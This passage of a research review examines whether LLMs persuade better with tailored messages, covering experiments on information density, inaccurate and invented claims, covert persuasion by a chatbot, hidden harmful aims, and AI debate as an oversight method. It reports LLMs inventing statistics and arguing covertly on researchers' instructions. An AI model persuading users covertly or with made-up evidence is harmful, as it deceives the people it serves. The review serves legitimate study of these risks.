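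Generic messages raised support by 6.2 points compared with the control group, tailored messages by 4.8 and mismatched messages by 3.1. The overall difference between generic and tailored messages could have been due to chance, but on sanctions against China the generic message did clearly better (11.9 points versus 7.3). Each additional fact about the reader added 0.13 points to the effect, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

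Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also tested conversation. In two experiments with 3,681 people in all, GPT-4 argued against participants' views on immigration or on political topics in schools. It sent participants a generic message or one tailored to their background, argued with them over six turns, or conducted a "motivational interview", a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons to change. All of these moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, except the motivational interview about immigration, which had no clear effect. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 2 points between methods, so they rule out a large benefit from this kind of tailoring but not a small one.

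### Why the results differ

Tailoring can help only if people respond differently to the same argument. Suppose argument A moves half of all listeners by 10 points and the other half by 8, while argument B moves the first half by 8 and the second by 10. If everyone hears A, the average change is 9 points. A persuader who always knew which argument suited the listener would achieve 10. If the listener's profile identifies the better argument only 60% of the time, the average is 9.2. If the persuader uses the opposite profile, it is 8.8.

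The apparent benefit of tailoring therefore depends on the comparison message. In this example, a tailored argument beats a generic one by 0.2 points but a mismatched one by 0.4. Some of the most favourable results come from comparisons with mismatched messages. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, asked people to compare iPhone adverts that an LLM had written for opposite personalities, such as extraverts and introverts. Extraverts tended to prefer the advert for extraverts, and results were similar for openness and conscientiousness but not for agreeableness. The preferences persisted when the researchers told people that an AI had written the adverts for different personalities.

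In that part of the research, no participant compared a tailored advert with a generic one. Participants also only rated how effective the adverts were, and it is easier to get a high rating than to change someone's mind. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also found that people rated political adverts as more persuasive when the adverts matched their personalities.

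*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* compared appeals tailored to a person's age, gender, politics and religiosity with generic and mismatched appeals. In its donation experiments, participants saw six short appeals for cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. In the first study, tailored appeals raised no more than generic ones, while mismatched appeals raised less. In the second, the average tailored appeal received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for a generic appeal and 11.0% for a mismatched one.

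The benefit of tailoring in the second study was about a quarter of a cent per appeal. All six appeals competed for the same ten cents, so some of this money may have come from the other charities, and the result does not show that tailoring made people more generous overall. It is also unclear why the benefit appeared only in the second study. That study reused the LLM's appeals from the first but recruited new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves. If the new writers were responsible for the benefit, tailoring should have helped human appeals more than the LLM's, but the researchers found no clear difference.

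Participants' ratings showed a more consistent drop in persuasiveness when an LLM's appeal was tailored to the wrong reader. In both studies, they rated these mismatched appeals as less persuasive than the LLM's generic ones. Mismatching made no clear difference to ratings of human-written appeals. Perhaps the LLM followed the profile more closely, so its appeals sounded odder to the wrong reader.

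The kind of data used for tailoring may matter too. Teeny and Matz argued that Hackenburg and Margetts should not have expected an effect from basic demographics, which were too crude, and that psychological traits would work better. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that party, race, age and gender strongly influence political attitudes, and that campaigns have this information but rarely know a voter's personality.

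An LLM also has to use the data well. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that tailoring only adds to a persuader's options. An ideal persuader would never do worse with a profile than without one, because it could always ignore the profile. GPT-4's tailored messages about China did worse than its untailored ones, which suggests that it used the profiles badly. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that it may have relied on stereotypes, for example by treating all Democrats as though they held the same views.

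In Argyle and colleagues' experiments, the profile seems to have changed how the messages were presented more than what they argued. When an LLM summarised the main argument of each message in a sentence, the summaries for tailored and generic messages largely overlapped. The researchers wanted this so they could test customisation without also changing the quality of the argument, but it means they mostly tested different ways of presenting the same argument. Belief tailoring, as in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments, gives the LLM a specific claim to answer, which should change the argument itself.

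The topic also matters. None of Hackenburg and Margetts's messages had much effect on support for renewable energy, which was already very high, so tailoring had little room to increase it. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, GPT-4's advantage over human opponents when it had a participant's profile was no longer statistically significant on the topics where opinions were strongest.

### The largest experiments

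*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared tailoring with other ways of making an LLM more persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 LLMs, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

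The experiments tested three ways of personalising the conversations. In the simplest, a form of belief tailoring, the LLM received the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. In the second, LLMs were trained on conversations that also included nine facts about each participant's demographics and politics. In the third, a separate model used all of this information to choose the most persuasive replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, an improvement of about 5%. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

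An effect this small is consistent with most of the earlier results, because an experiment that can only detect differences of 2 points will usually miss one of half a point. It also suggests that richer data do not automatically make tailoring much more persuasive, since these LLMs had people's own reasons as well as their demographics. However, LLMs without this information could still adapt to participants' replies, so the 0.43-point estimate excludes whatever that adaptation adds.

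Conversation made a larger difference. LLMs were 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, whereas conversation added nothing in Argyle and colleagues' experiments. Part of the gain may come from adaptation, but a conversation also has room for many more arguments than a 200-word message.

Other methods made the conversations more persuasive, but often less accurate. The table shows how each method changed the persuasive effect and the share of checkable claims that were accurate.

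| Method | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on earlier successful conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Telling the LLM to focus on facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 (GPT-4o and GPT-4.5) |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
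| Telling an LLM to use made-up information (Llama 405B) | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

The first two rows are forms of post-training, which adjusts a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. These are each method's best results, so comparing them with the average for personalisation exaggerates the difference. Adding the reply-choosing model to leading LLMs that companies had already trained extensively increased the persuasive effect by only 0.63 points on average, not much more than personalisation did.

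The first row also includes some tailoring. At each turn, the LLM wrote at least 12 replies, and a second model predicted which would change the participant's mind most, given the conversation so far. The best reply for someone worried about cost may differ from the best reply for someone worried about fairness. Some of the gain could therefore come from adapting replies better to each conversation, even though the researchers did not count this as personalisation.

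### Information density

The most persuasive of the eight prompts instructed the LLM to concentrate on facts and evidence. Conversations using it moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt whose only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Two prompts that called for more attention to the listener did worse than the basic one: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal stories.

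Hackenburg and colleagues explain much of this through information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. Across prompts, each extra claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in the persuasive effect. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the methods they tested, and 75% among models that companies had post-trained.

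But the number of claims doesn't fully explain the gains in persuasion. The reply-choosing model made the Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive while adding only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 points, or roughly a seventh of the gain. Perhaps the reply-choosing model picked better claims or timed them better. The researchers also did not assign the number of claims directly, and a prompt that asks for facts may also change other things, such as how organised an argument sounds.

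### Did falsehoods do the persuading?

The researchers checked 466,769 claims made by the LLMs and counted 81% as accurate, meaning they scored above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. An LLM that could search the web assigned the scores, which agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84).

The most persuasive methods were usually less accurate. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% for the other prompts. Newer models were not reliably more accurate. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released over two years earlier.

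The experiments do not show that the LLMs became more persuasive by making things up. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would produce a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. The LLM would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, but also about 16 accurate claims instead of five.

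The researchers tested in two ways whether inaccurate claims make an LLM more persuasive. After controlling for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that more inaccurate claims increased persuasion. Telling Llama 405B to use made-up information also made it no more persuasive than the ordinary information prompt did. The second test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. We can infer little from it about an LLM that invents its best evidence, as GPT-4o did for some conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' experiments.

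The simplest explanation is that the falsehoods were mostly a byproduct of the number of facts requested. An LLM that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes will use up the well-established ones and move on to claims it is less likely to get right. Training on successful conversations made the Llama models more accurate without clearly changing how persuasive they were, which suggests that accuracy and persuasion can vary separately.

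The side that an LLM argues for can also affect its accuracy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had LLMs argue for one of the two leading candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The LLMs relied mainly on facts and evidence, but in all three countries they made more inaccurate claims when supporting the candidate on the political right. Costello and colleagues' LLMs also made more false claims when promoting conspiracy theories than when debunking them. But a preference for a candidate is neither true nor false, so the election experiments show a difference in the accuracy of the LLMs' claims, not whether truth is more persuasive.

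### Can listeners tell the difference?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence on whether inaccurate claims persuade. It compared several leading LLMs with ordinary people, championship debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations. The first three of its four experiments covered ten British policy issues. The LLMs beat the debaters by 6 points, and by about 4 after the debaters had practised against the AI and studied its responses.

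Newer work has superseded *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and people. Most of the models it covered were much older, the results varied widely between studies, and more than half of the comparisons used a single message instead of a conversation. Only one of the seven studies, by Salvi and colleagues, tested personalisation, so the meta-analysis could not estimate how much tailoring adds.

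The AI's lead over the experts depended on how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their sense of being understood fell by 7. This suggests the AI's advantage came more from the amount of information it provided than from rapport.

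In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. They were no more persuasive in these conversations than in the others. The AI used fewer words expressing total certainty than people did, so confident wording did not explain its success here, although it seemed to in the quiz where Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than people.

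An LLM checked the accuracy of the claims. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims, accounting for 89% of the variation compared with 75%. Within conversations, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Participants' suspicions that their partner had "lied or made things up" were almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05).

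These are associations, because the researchers did not randomly assign true or false claims. A persuader might make more inaccurate claims in conversations that are going well, or on issues where opinions are easier to change. Still, the results cast doubt on the idea that people naturally give more weight to accurate evidence. People seem to miss falsehoods they would have to look up to detect, as in Danry and colleagues' experiment.

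The results are harder to reconcile with Fay and colleagues' finding that messages written to be false persuaded readers less. However, the people who wrote those messages had less freedom than an LLM to hide a falsehood among true statements.

If listeners respond to claims without regard to accuracy, having better evidence helps the truthful side only when its opponent is also limited to real evidence. Suppose one persuader knows ten good facts in favour of a true conclusion, while another can find only three for the false one. If the second persuader invents seven more, both have ten claims to make. Accuracy then depends on whoever builds the LLM and writes its instructions. The LLMs in the 2026 experiments all had the same information-based strategy in the policy conversations, yet some were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

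### Does any of this happen outside the laboratory?

All of these researchers paid their participants, so they had their attention. Participants in the 2025 experiments could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they continued for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes. The policy conversations of 2026 typically lasted 14 minutes. Outside a study, few people would choose to spend that long reading arguments against their own views. Argyle and colleagues expect even the smaller effects they found to shrink when messages compete with everything else people see.

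The fourth of the 2026 experiments provides the strongest evidence that the effects go beyond survey answers. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus each and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked with Claude Opus 4.6, others with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, and a control group talked with an AI about something else. Compared with the control group, people gave about 21 pence more after talking with Claude and 7 pence more after talking with a canvasser. The researchers gave Claude no profiles of the participants and instructed it to use concrete facts to explain what a donation would achieve.

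The money was real, so participants were not simply telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But it was a small windfall, and giving away part of it is much easier than changing a vote. The researchers cite earlier work in which changes in attitude did not predict changes in behaviour. In that work, the information-heavy conversations that changed opinions most were also less effective at getting people to take political action. Results about opinions may therefore be a poor guide to what people do.

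Most of the effect also faded. Among people who took part in a follow-up five to ten months after the policy experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers offered its participants another £1, and neither Claude nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much the participants gave.

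By contrast, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that most of the effect of debunking conspiracy theories remained after two months. Well-supported corrections could last longer than other kinds of persuasion, which would give truth an advantage. But the difference could also arise because the debunking experiments used a different topic, a different LLM and a shorter follow-up, or because the LLM responded to people's own reasons.

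Profile tailoring may work even less well in practice than in these experiments, because participants had usually just supplied accurate information about themselves. A campaign relies on records that are often incomplete or out of date, and mismatched messages can be less persuasive than generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts's participants were also 3 percentage points more likely to think that an AI had written a tailored message than a generic one.

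A chatbot that someone uses every day might have months of conversation showing which arguments they have rejected and whose judgement they trust. They might also trust the chatbot itself. Both could make it more persuasive. None of these experiments gave an LLM that much information about the listener or that long a relationship with them, so the half-point gain from personalisation may not apply to such a chatbot.

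## Does tailoring help falsehood more than truth?

On average, tailoring makes an LLM only about half a point more persuasive, but one side could gain much more than the other. If tailoring added 1.5 points to false arguments and took 0.5 points away from true ones, the average gain would still be half a point. Tailoring changes truth's advantage by the interaction effect, which is what tailoring adds to true arguments minus what it adds to false ones. In this example, truth's advantage would shrink by 2 points.

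No published experiment seems to have randomly varied both the truth of the conclusion and the tailoring of the argument. A few come close, and there are reasonable arguments both that tailoring would help falsehood more and that it would help truth more.

### More arguments to choose from

A liar who can invent evidence has more arguments to choose from than an honest persuader, and a wide choice is most useful to someone who knows the listener. A simple model with made-up numbers illustrates how tailoring could erase truth's advantage.

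Suppose an argument's appeal varies across listeners in a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a listener's reaction to one argument doesn't predict their reaction to another. A persuader who knows nothing about the listener can expect an appeal of 0 from any argument. A persuader who knows exactly what each listener will like can pick the most appealing argument, which has an expected appeal of 0.85 from a choice of 3, 1.54 from 10 and 2.04 from 30. Now suppose that every honest argument gets an extra 1.0 of appeal, but only three honest arguments exist.

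| Persuader | Untailored | Tailored | Gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 3 arguments | 1.00 | 1.85 | 0.85 |
| Liar, 3 arguments | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Liar, 10 arguments | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Liar, 30 arguments | 0 | 2.04 | 2.04 |

Without tailoring, truth leads every liar by 1.0. With tailoring, truth keeps that whole lead if the liar has only three arguments, as truth does, because tailoring then helps both sides equally. Truth's lead shrinks against a liar who has 10 arguments (1.85 against 1.54). The liar overtakes truth at 20 arguments and is ahead with 30 (2.04 against 1.85).

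Small changes to the model can reverse the result. Each extra argument adds less than the one before, so the honest persuader, who has few, benefits most from finding another. With five arguments instead of three, the honest persuader would score 2.16 and beat the liar, who has 30. The liar's arguments may also overlap. If the 30 are variations on five ideas, and listeners who dislike one variation on an idea dislike every variation on it, the liar's score falls to 1.16.

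The model also assumes that persuaders know exactly what will appeal to each listener. If their predictions are only correlated with listeners' real reactions, the gain from tailoring is proportional to the correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, truth scores 1.25 and the liar with 30 arguments scores 0.61. Tailoring therefore cuts truth's lead from 1.0 to 0.64, but the liar would need a correlation above about 0.84 to overtake truth.

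The small average effect of profile tailoring suggests that LLMs are far from that, either because profiles predict reactions poorly or because most arguments appeal about equally to everyone. Belief tailoring could come closer, because people who explain why they half believe a conspiracy theory have told the persuader what they find convincing.

### Clearing up a particular misunderstanding

Tailoring could instead help truth more, because people often reject a true claim over one specific mistake. Suppose, again as an illustration, that people distrust a safe vaccine for one of five mistaken reasons, all equally common. A short message can correct only one of them. The correction raises trust by 20 points among people who hold that reason and does nothing for the others. A generic honest message raises trust by 4 points on average, while an honest persuader who first asks for the listener's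 reason can raise it by 20.

An invented story about side effects might frighten everyone, whatever they thought before. If it lowers trust by 10 points with or without tailoring, then tailoring moves truth from 6 points behind the story to 10 points ahead of it.

This benefit should shrink when the persuader can say more, because a longer generic message could correct all five mistakes. LLMs can make dozens of claims in one conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials in which AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. It is unclear how much of that reduction came from answering people's own reasons and how much from the quantity of evidence.

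### Messages that nobody else sees

A persuader who tailors messages usually sends them privately, so listeners can't easily compare what they heard. *Private Bayesian Persuasion* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2019) analyses a persuader who can send each member of a group a separate message. An example shows why separate messages can matter even when every listener reasons perfectly.

Three committee members vote on a project that has a 40% chance of being sound. Each votes for it if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be sound. An adviser knows whether it is sound, and the members know the adviser's strategy for sending endorsements. If the project is sound, the adviser always endorses it to all three members.

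If the adviser has to make one public statement, he can endorse unsound projects at most two-thirds of the time and still be followed. At that rate, an endorsed project has a 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 50% chance of being sound. Nobody would follow him if the chance were any lower.

He can do better by advising each member privately. When a project is unsound, he picks two members at random and endorses it to them, but admits to the third that it is unsound. Each member still receives an endorsement for two-thirds of unsound projects, so an endorsement still leaves her 50% sure that the project is sound. But each unsound project now gets two of the three votes, so the committee approves all of them instead of two-thirds.

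Each member's beliefs are equally accurate whether the adviser speaks publicly or privately. On average, she gives a sound project a 50% chance of being sound and an unsound one a 33% chance. An experiment that tested one listener at a time would therefore find the same 17-point truth advantage in both cases and miss the damage to the group's decision. The members could undo the damage by comparing messages, because any disagreement between the messages would reveal that the project was unsound.

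The adviser in this example chose at random whom to mislead, so the harm came from the messages being private, not from tailoring. Tailoring would make the deception harder to spot, since people expect personalised messages to differ.

However, private persuasion may be hard to do through an everyday chatbot. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot for 3,160 American voters and asked those who already used AI to provide a summary of their preferences from their usual chatbot. After four weeks, the researchers instructed the new chatbot to argue covertly against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

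Four in ten of the people assigned to covert persuasion never came across the topic, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about economics. The group as a whole also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it. So familiarity and some personal information did not make the chatbot a powerful covert persuader, although its remarks on the topic were brief and the experiment did not vary how much information it had about each person.

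Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could detect covert persuasion by checking whether a chatbot's answers to the same prompts change over time. Tailored persuasion would be harder to detect this way, because an auditor would have to imitate many kinds of users to find out what the chatbot tells each kind.

### Harmful and helpful hidden aims

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) is the published experiment closest in design to the missing one. In it, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain each picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o over 5 to 10 turns. The experiment varied whether GPT-4o's hidden aim was harmful or helpful, and whether it had a profile of the person.

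In four of the six groups, GPT-4o had a hidden aim. The aim was either harmful, such as encouraging spending, or a matching "prosocial" one, such as pointing out cheaper alternatives. In two of these groups, GPT-4o also had a profile of the person's demographics, personality, values and initial belief. In the other two, it had instructions to keep its replies generic. Before and after the conversation, participants gave a 0-to-100 rating to a related statement, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. The table shows how far belief moved toward the hidden aim.

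| Hidden aim | Without a profile | With a profile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +9.70 | +10.38 | +0.68 |
| Prosocial | −2.77 | −0.36 | +2.41 |

The profile made no significant difference to either aim. Shen and colleagues do not report testing whether it helped one aim more than the other, but their averages give a difference of +1.73 points in favor of the prosocial aim. Given the spread of the results and about 172 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly −5 to +8 points. An experiment of this size would reliably detect only a difference of about 9 points or more. For comparison, belief moved by 3.45 points among people who talked to a chatbot with neither a hidden aim nor a profile.

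Even a precise estimate would not have shown whether tailoring helps falsehood, because a chatbot with a harmful aim can argue for a true conclusion. One statement was that AI tools in education can help people learn, which a chatbot could promote for a company's benefit and still be right. Another was that overworking can improve life outcomes, which is bad advice for most people but probably true of some. The prosocial chatbot wasn't necessarily honest either, since it chose from the same list of manipulative tactics as the harmful one, including fear, guilt and flattery.

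For the same reason, the large gap between the two aims is not evidence that falsehood persuades better than truth. Shen and colleagues suggest that many participants may already have held the views the prosocial chatbot promoted, which would have left it less room to change their minds.

### Invented statistics with a personal touch

In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) instead varied whether the evidence could be false. They had 33 people debate GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions such as whether to limit space tourism until safety rules improve. Each participant defended their own view over three rounds. Participants also took part in other kinds of debate and read two static arguments.

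In one kind of debate, GPT-4o-mini had the participant's demographics and personality scores. In another, it was told to cite realistic statistics with sources, and allowed to make them up if it had no real ones. A "mixed" version combined the two. The table shows how far participants moved towards GPT-4o-mini's side on a seven-point scale.

| | No instruction to cite statistics | Invented statistics allowed |
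|---|---|---|
| Without a profile | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| With a profile | 0.48 | 1.15 |

The profile reduced the effect by 0.30 points in ordinary debates and increased it by 0.32 points when GPT-4o-mini could invent statistics. This 0.63-point difference could easily be due to chance, because each average has a margin of error of about 0.46 points either way, which gives the difference a margin of roughly 0.9. Taken at face value, the results fit the model of a liar with many arguments, since tailoring helped only the persuader who could lie.

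Only the mixed version used three copies of the model, which exchanged private messages about each reply before sending it. One analyzed the profile, one found or invented statistics to suit that person, and one wrote the reply. This planning could have made the debates more persuasive even without a profile or false statistics. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their design combined these factors.

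Their transcripts do show how a liar might use a profile. In a debate about moderating social media, the first copy guessed that a participant who was a teacher would worry about censorship stifling critical thinking. The second supplied a survey by a "Digital Safety Institute", in which 62% of users said moderation leads to healthier discussion. The finished reply presented moderation as a way for everyone to be heard, citing the survey as evidence.

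Without a profile, some of GPT-4o-mini's statistics were poorly suited to the participant. It told one person who favoured rules on climate reporting how much the rules would cost corporations, which was unlikely to trouble someone with that view. With a profile but no special instruction on statistics, it used much of its space to sympathise with participants and restate their opinions. That left less room for facts, so the weak result may reflect clumsy tailoring more than a limit on honest persuasion. GPT-4o-mini was also not told to be accurate in the ordinary debates, and the topics were matters of opinion, so the comparison concerns freely invented evidence rather than true and false conclusions.

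### Tailoring on the side of truth

Other researchers have tested tailored arguments only in support of the truth. Proma, Pate and colleagues ran a small simulated social network around the 2024 American presidential election (*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, 2025). Their 1,265 participants rated political statements about subjects such as immigration and inflation on a five-point scale. Two-thirds of the statements were false.

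Participants could then change their answers after seeing other people's. Each person in the control group saw three answers from other participants. Those in the treatment group saw two, along with a message from an LLM that had access to the correct answer. The LLM drew on news articles from sources it predicted the participant would prefer, and argued in a style chosen to suit that participant. Ratings moved towards the truth by 0.35 points with the LLM and 0.10 without it, whether the statement was true or false.

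The LLM also affected whom people listened to next. About 70% of participants who saw its messages chose to follow it at least once. The other people they chose to follow were also more accurate, averaging 1.55 on a scale from 0 for the most accurate answer to 4 for the least, compared with 2.02 in the control group. This average excluded the LLM, so its own accuracy doesn't explain the difference. If that happens on real platforms, honest tailored messages could also benefit people other than those who receive them.

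But Proma and colleagues did not test a generic LLM or a dishonest one. Participants may have responded to the facts rather than the tailoring. The researchers warn that a malicious version could plausibly spread misinformation in the same way.

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, compared two kinds of tailoring among 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. In both, an LLM fact-checked the claim each participant had described. One version tailored the information, while the other tailored the argument to the participant's values. Both reduced confidence in the claim, compared with an unrelated conversation and with a simple statement that the claim was incorrect. Their effects did not differ significantly.

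That suggests adding appeals to values to a good factual answer doesn't help much, at least for corrections. The simple statement was untailored, but it also offered no evidence, so we can't tell from it how well a well-argued generic correction would have worked. People with the strongest initial belief in fraud changed their minds the most, which is encouraging for honest tailoring, but nobody in these experiments heard a tailored argument that the fraud was real.

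Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of adapting a message during conversation. They gave American voters AI-generated warnings about election misinformation, either as static articles or as chatbot conversations. These warnings, too, all promoted accurate beliefs.

Several other recent experiments varied one of the two factors and held the other constant. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) compared models at different stages of training, including a misaligned one, but gave every model the same kind of profile. The researchers chose this design because they misread the 81.2% figure from Salvi and colleagues' debates as the effect of personalisation alone. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) crossed two factors, with 240 participants, but both were kinds of tailoring: adapting the AI's manner to the listener's personality,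 and adapting the framing of its arguments to the listener's demographics and values.

### A two-by-two experiment

A direct test would need four groups. An LLM would argue for either the true or the false answer to a factual question, using either a tailored or a generic argument.

The researchers should choose questions that about half of people answer correctly unaided, so that neither side starts with an advantage. They could ask every participant to explain their answer, then show them a written argument that either responds to the explanation or ignores it. The arguments would be matched in length and number of facts, and using written ones would avoid the adaptation that happens in any live chat.

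A weak generic argument would make tailoring look better than it is, so the generic argument should ideally be the one that persuaded the most people in a pilot study. An argument tailored to someone else is a useful extra comparison but a poor substitute for a generic one, because mismatched arguments can do worse than generic ones, as in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*.

The interaction effect is the difference between two differences:

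*I* = (true tailored − true generic) − (false tailored − false generic)

Let *σ* be the standard deviation of people's belief changes and *N* the total number of participants, with *N*/4 in each group. The variance of each group's average is *σ*² divided by *N*/4, or 4*σ*²/*N*. The groups are independent, so these four variances add, giving *I* a variance of 16*σ*²/*N* and a standard error of 4*σ*/√*N*.

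For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be 2.8 times its standard error. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the 80% chance.) With a standard deviation of 20 points and an interaction of 2 points,

*N* = (2.8 × 4*σ* / *I*)² = (2.8 × 4 × 20 / 2)² = 112² = 12,544.

The experiment would therefore need about 12,500 people, or 3,136 in each group. The assumed standard deviation may be slightly low, since the standard deviations in Shen and colleagues' groups were between 20 and 23 points. At 22 points, the experiment would need about 15,200 people.

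Detecting a 2-point difference between two groups would take about 3,100 people in all, a quarter as many. So an experiment can be large enough to measure the average effect of tailoring but still far too small to measure the interaction. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political persuasion had nearly 77,000 participants, so a large enough study is feasible.

Even 12,500 people might be too few. A 2-point interaction would be more than four times the average gain from personalisation in those political experiments, so tailoring would have to affect true and false arguments very differently to produce one. Detecting a half-point interaction would take about 200,000 people. With 12,500 people, even an estimate of exactly zero would have a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +1.4 points.

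The researchers would also have to decide whether the LLM may invent evidence. If falsehood gains more from tailoring because liars have more arguments to choose from, limiting both sides to accurate statements should shrink the interaction. Testing this directly would take eight groups, four with that limit and four without, and about 50,000 people to detect a 2-point difference between the two interactions.

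The answer could also depend on how the gain is measured. Suppose tailoring raises the agreement rate from 90% to 92% for truth and from 60% to 65% for falsehood. Falsehood gains more in percentage points (5 against 2), but the odds of agreement rise slightly more for truth (28% against 24%). Researchers should therefore choose the measure in advance and report the starting agreement rates.

The experiment could save money by having each participant hear all four kinds of argument, each about a different question. It would then need at most about 3,100 people, and fewer if some people are generally easier to persuade than others, because comparing each person with themselves removes that variation. But one argument could affect the next. Participants who catch the LLM in a lie may trust it less afterwards, as quiz takers seemed to do with Claude, and the true arguments that follow would then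 look weaker than they are. Randomising the order would spread this effect across the four kinds of argument but not remove it. The researchers could check for it by analysing each person's first argument separately, though with a quarter of the data.

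## Does an honest opponent restore truth's advantage?

In nearly all the experiments so far, the listener heard one persuader and no reply. Truth's advantage was often small, and it mostly disappeared among people who were unsure. Debate, the oversight method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds an opponent who gains by exposing false claims. Researchers test it by counting how often a judge who knows less than the debaters picks the right answer. These experiments varied whether the judge heard an opponent, but only one also varied whether the arguments were tailored to the judge.

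### The debate game

Irving and colleagues wanted a way to train AI systems on questions so hard that people can't answer them or check the answers. In their method, two AIs receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the AI that gave the most useful true information. One AI's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from letting the other's mistake pass.

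Training would reinforce whatever wins debates. If refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one, lying should lose more often than honesty, and both AIs should learn to give answers that survive criticism from an equally capable opponent. After training, people could use the AI's answers without holding a debate each time. Irving and colleagues proved that debate works for ideal debaters, but they say the claim about lies needs testing on real people and real questions.

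For example, suppose two AIs debate how many prime numbers there are below about a million. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test them all. The first AI states the total and how many primes lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent points to that half. The first AI then has to divide that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number, which is the only one the judge needs to test. If the first AI's original total was wrong, its claim about this number must be false. In the terms of complexity theory, perfect debaters could lead a judge who can do only quick calculations to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the large class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though perhaps in an enormous amount of time.

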